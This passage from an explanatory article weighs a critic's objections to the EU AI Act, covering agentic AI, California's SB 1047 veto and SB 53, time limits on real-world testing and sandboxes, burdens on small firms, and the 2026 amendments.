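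His first criticism is that the negotiators rushed the end of the talks, concentrated on large models and missed the recent development of interactive and agentic AI. The last round did run from 6 to 8 December 2023, with one sitting of about 22 hours. His point about large models and agents is only partly right. Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for, whatever the size of the model inside it, and its definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". An agent that sorts job applications is therefore subject to the high-risk rules like any other recruitment software. But the Act has no rules specifically for agents, and none of the 47 recitals that explain the 2026 amendments mentions them. His complaint about agents is also hard to reconcile with his claim that AI cannot plan.

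#### Binding rules elsewhere

Vedel warns that none of Europe's partners has chosen binding law of this kind, and that even California's Democratic governor gave it up. He was almost certainly thinking of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. But the remark was too sweeping even when he wrote it. Newsom signed a law that same month requiring large generative AI services to help people identify AI-made content, and South Korea passed a general AI law that December with duties for "high-impact" systems.

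A few months later, Vedel could no longer cite California as a place that had given up on binding rules. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, and companies can be fined up to a million dollars per violation. SB 53 is much narrower than the AI Act and does not cover small companies or everyday uses such as recruitment, so Vedel can still describe the Act as unusually broad.

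#### The six-month limit on tests

His most specific complaint is about trials in real market conditions and regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. He writes that the Act limits both to six months, down from two years in its first version. He calls this a factory for creating bias, because biological, climatic and commercial phenomena all follow yearly cycles, and a test should cover at least two cycles. For example, a system that forecasts hospital admissions might look accurate after a summer trial and then fail in the flu season.

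The Act is more flexible than this:

- **Tests outside a sandbox.** The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* sets a limit of six months, which the company can extend by another six. It must notify the authority beforehand and explain why it needs the time, according to the full clause on the legal site activeMind.legal.
- **Sandboxes themselves.** Article 57 speaks only of a "limited time" under a plan that the company agrees with the authorities. It sets no six-month limit.
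- **Real-world tests inside a sandbox.** Article 76, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, allows the authorities to waive the six-month limit.

A company can therefore test for one full year outside a sandbox, and possibly for two inside one if the authority agrees. Vedel is wrong about sandboxes and leaves out the extension, but he is partly right, because a start-up cannot plan on two years of testing when they depend on a waiver the authority may refuse.

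There is also good reason for a limit, because the tests expose people to a system that nobody has yet shown to meet the safety requirements, and the company can often study seasonal effects in older data instead. The 2026 amendments kept the limit but opened real-world testing to more products. They also gave member states until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, a year longer than before. This delay may matter more than the time limit to a company that wants to test now.

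#### Small firms and simplification

Vedel argues that heavy rules hurt small, growing companies most. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers over many more sales. The first companies to enter a digital market have an advantage, and a firm that spends its first year on paperwork may never catch up.

The best reply from the Act's defenders is that the duties on large models, which Vedel regards as a distraction, partly protect small companies. Most small firms build their products on someone else's model, which they cannot inspect. If the law left the large developers alone, these firms would have to answer for faults they could neither see nor correct. The Act instead requires suppliers of models and components to give the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply.

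Faddoul also argues that Mappy, a French pioneer of online route planning, lost to Google Maps because no rules ensured fair competition between search services. However, he is defending the EU's laws on large platforms, which impose more duties on larger companies, while the AI Act's duties depend mainly on risk. A five-person firm selling recruitment software has the same basic obligations as a multinational, so Vedel's complaint still has force for small companies in high-risk fields.

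He predicted that applying the Act properly would take years and that the EU would need to simplify it. Both proved right within about a year. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified form for technical documentation and a lighter procedure for quality management. The labelling and transparency duties that Vedel supported took effect in August 2026, the law firm Cobalt notes, but generative systems already on the market had four more months to mark their output.

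The European Union accepted that the burden had been "heavier than expected", but blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which left companies preparing for rules without knowing how to meet them. Vedel had put more of the blame on the Act itself. The amendments fit the EU's explanation better, since they mostly give companies more time and less paperwork while keeping the main safety requirements. They also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, a form of the image misuse he had warned about.
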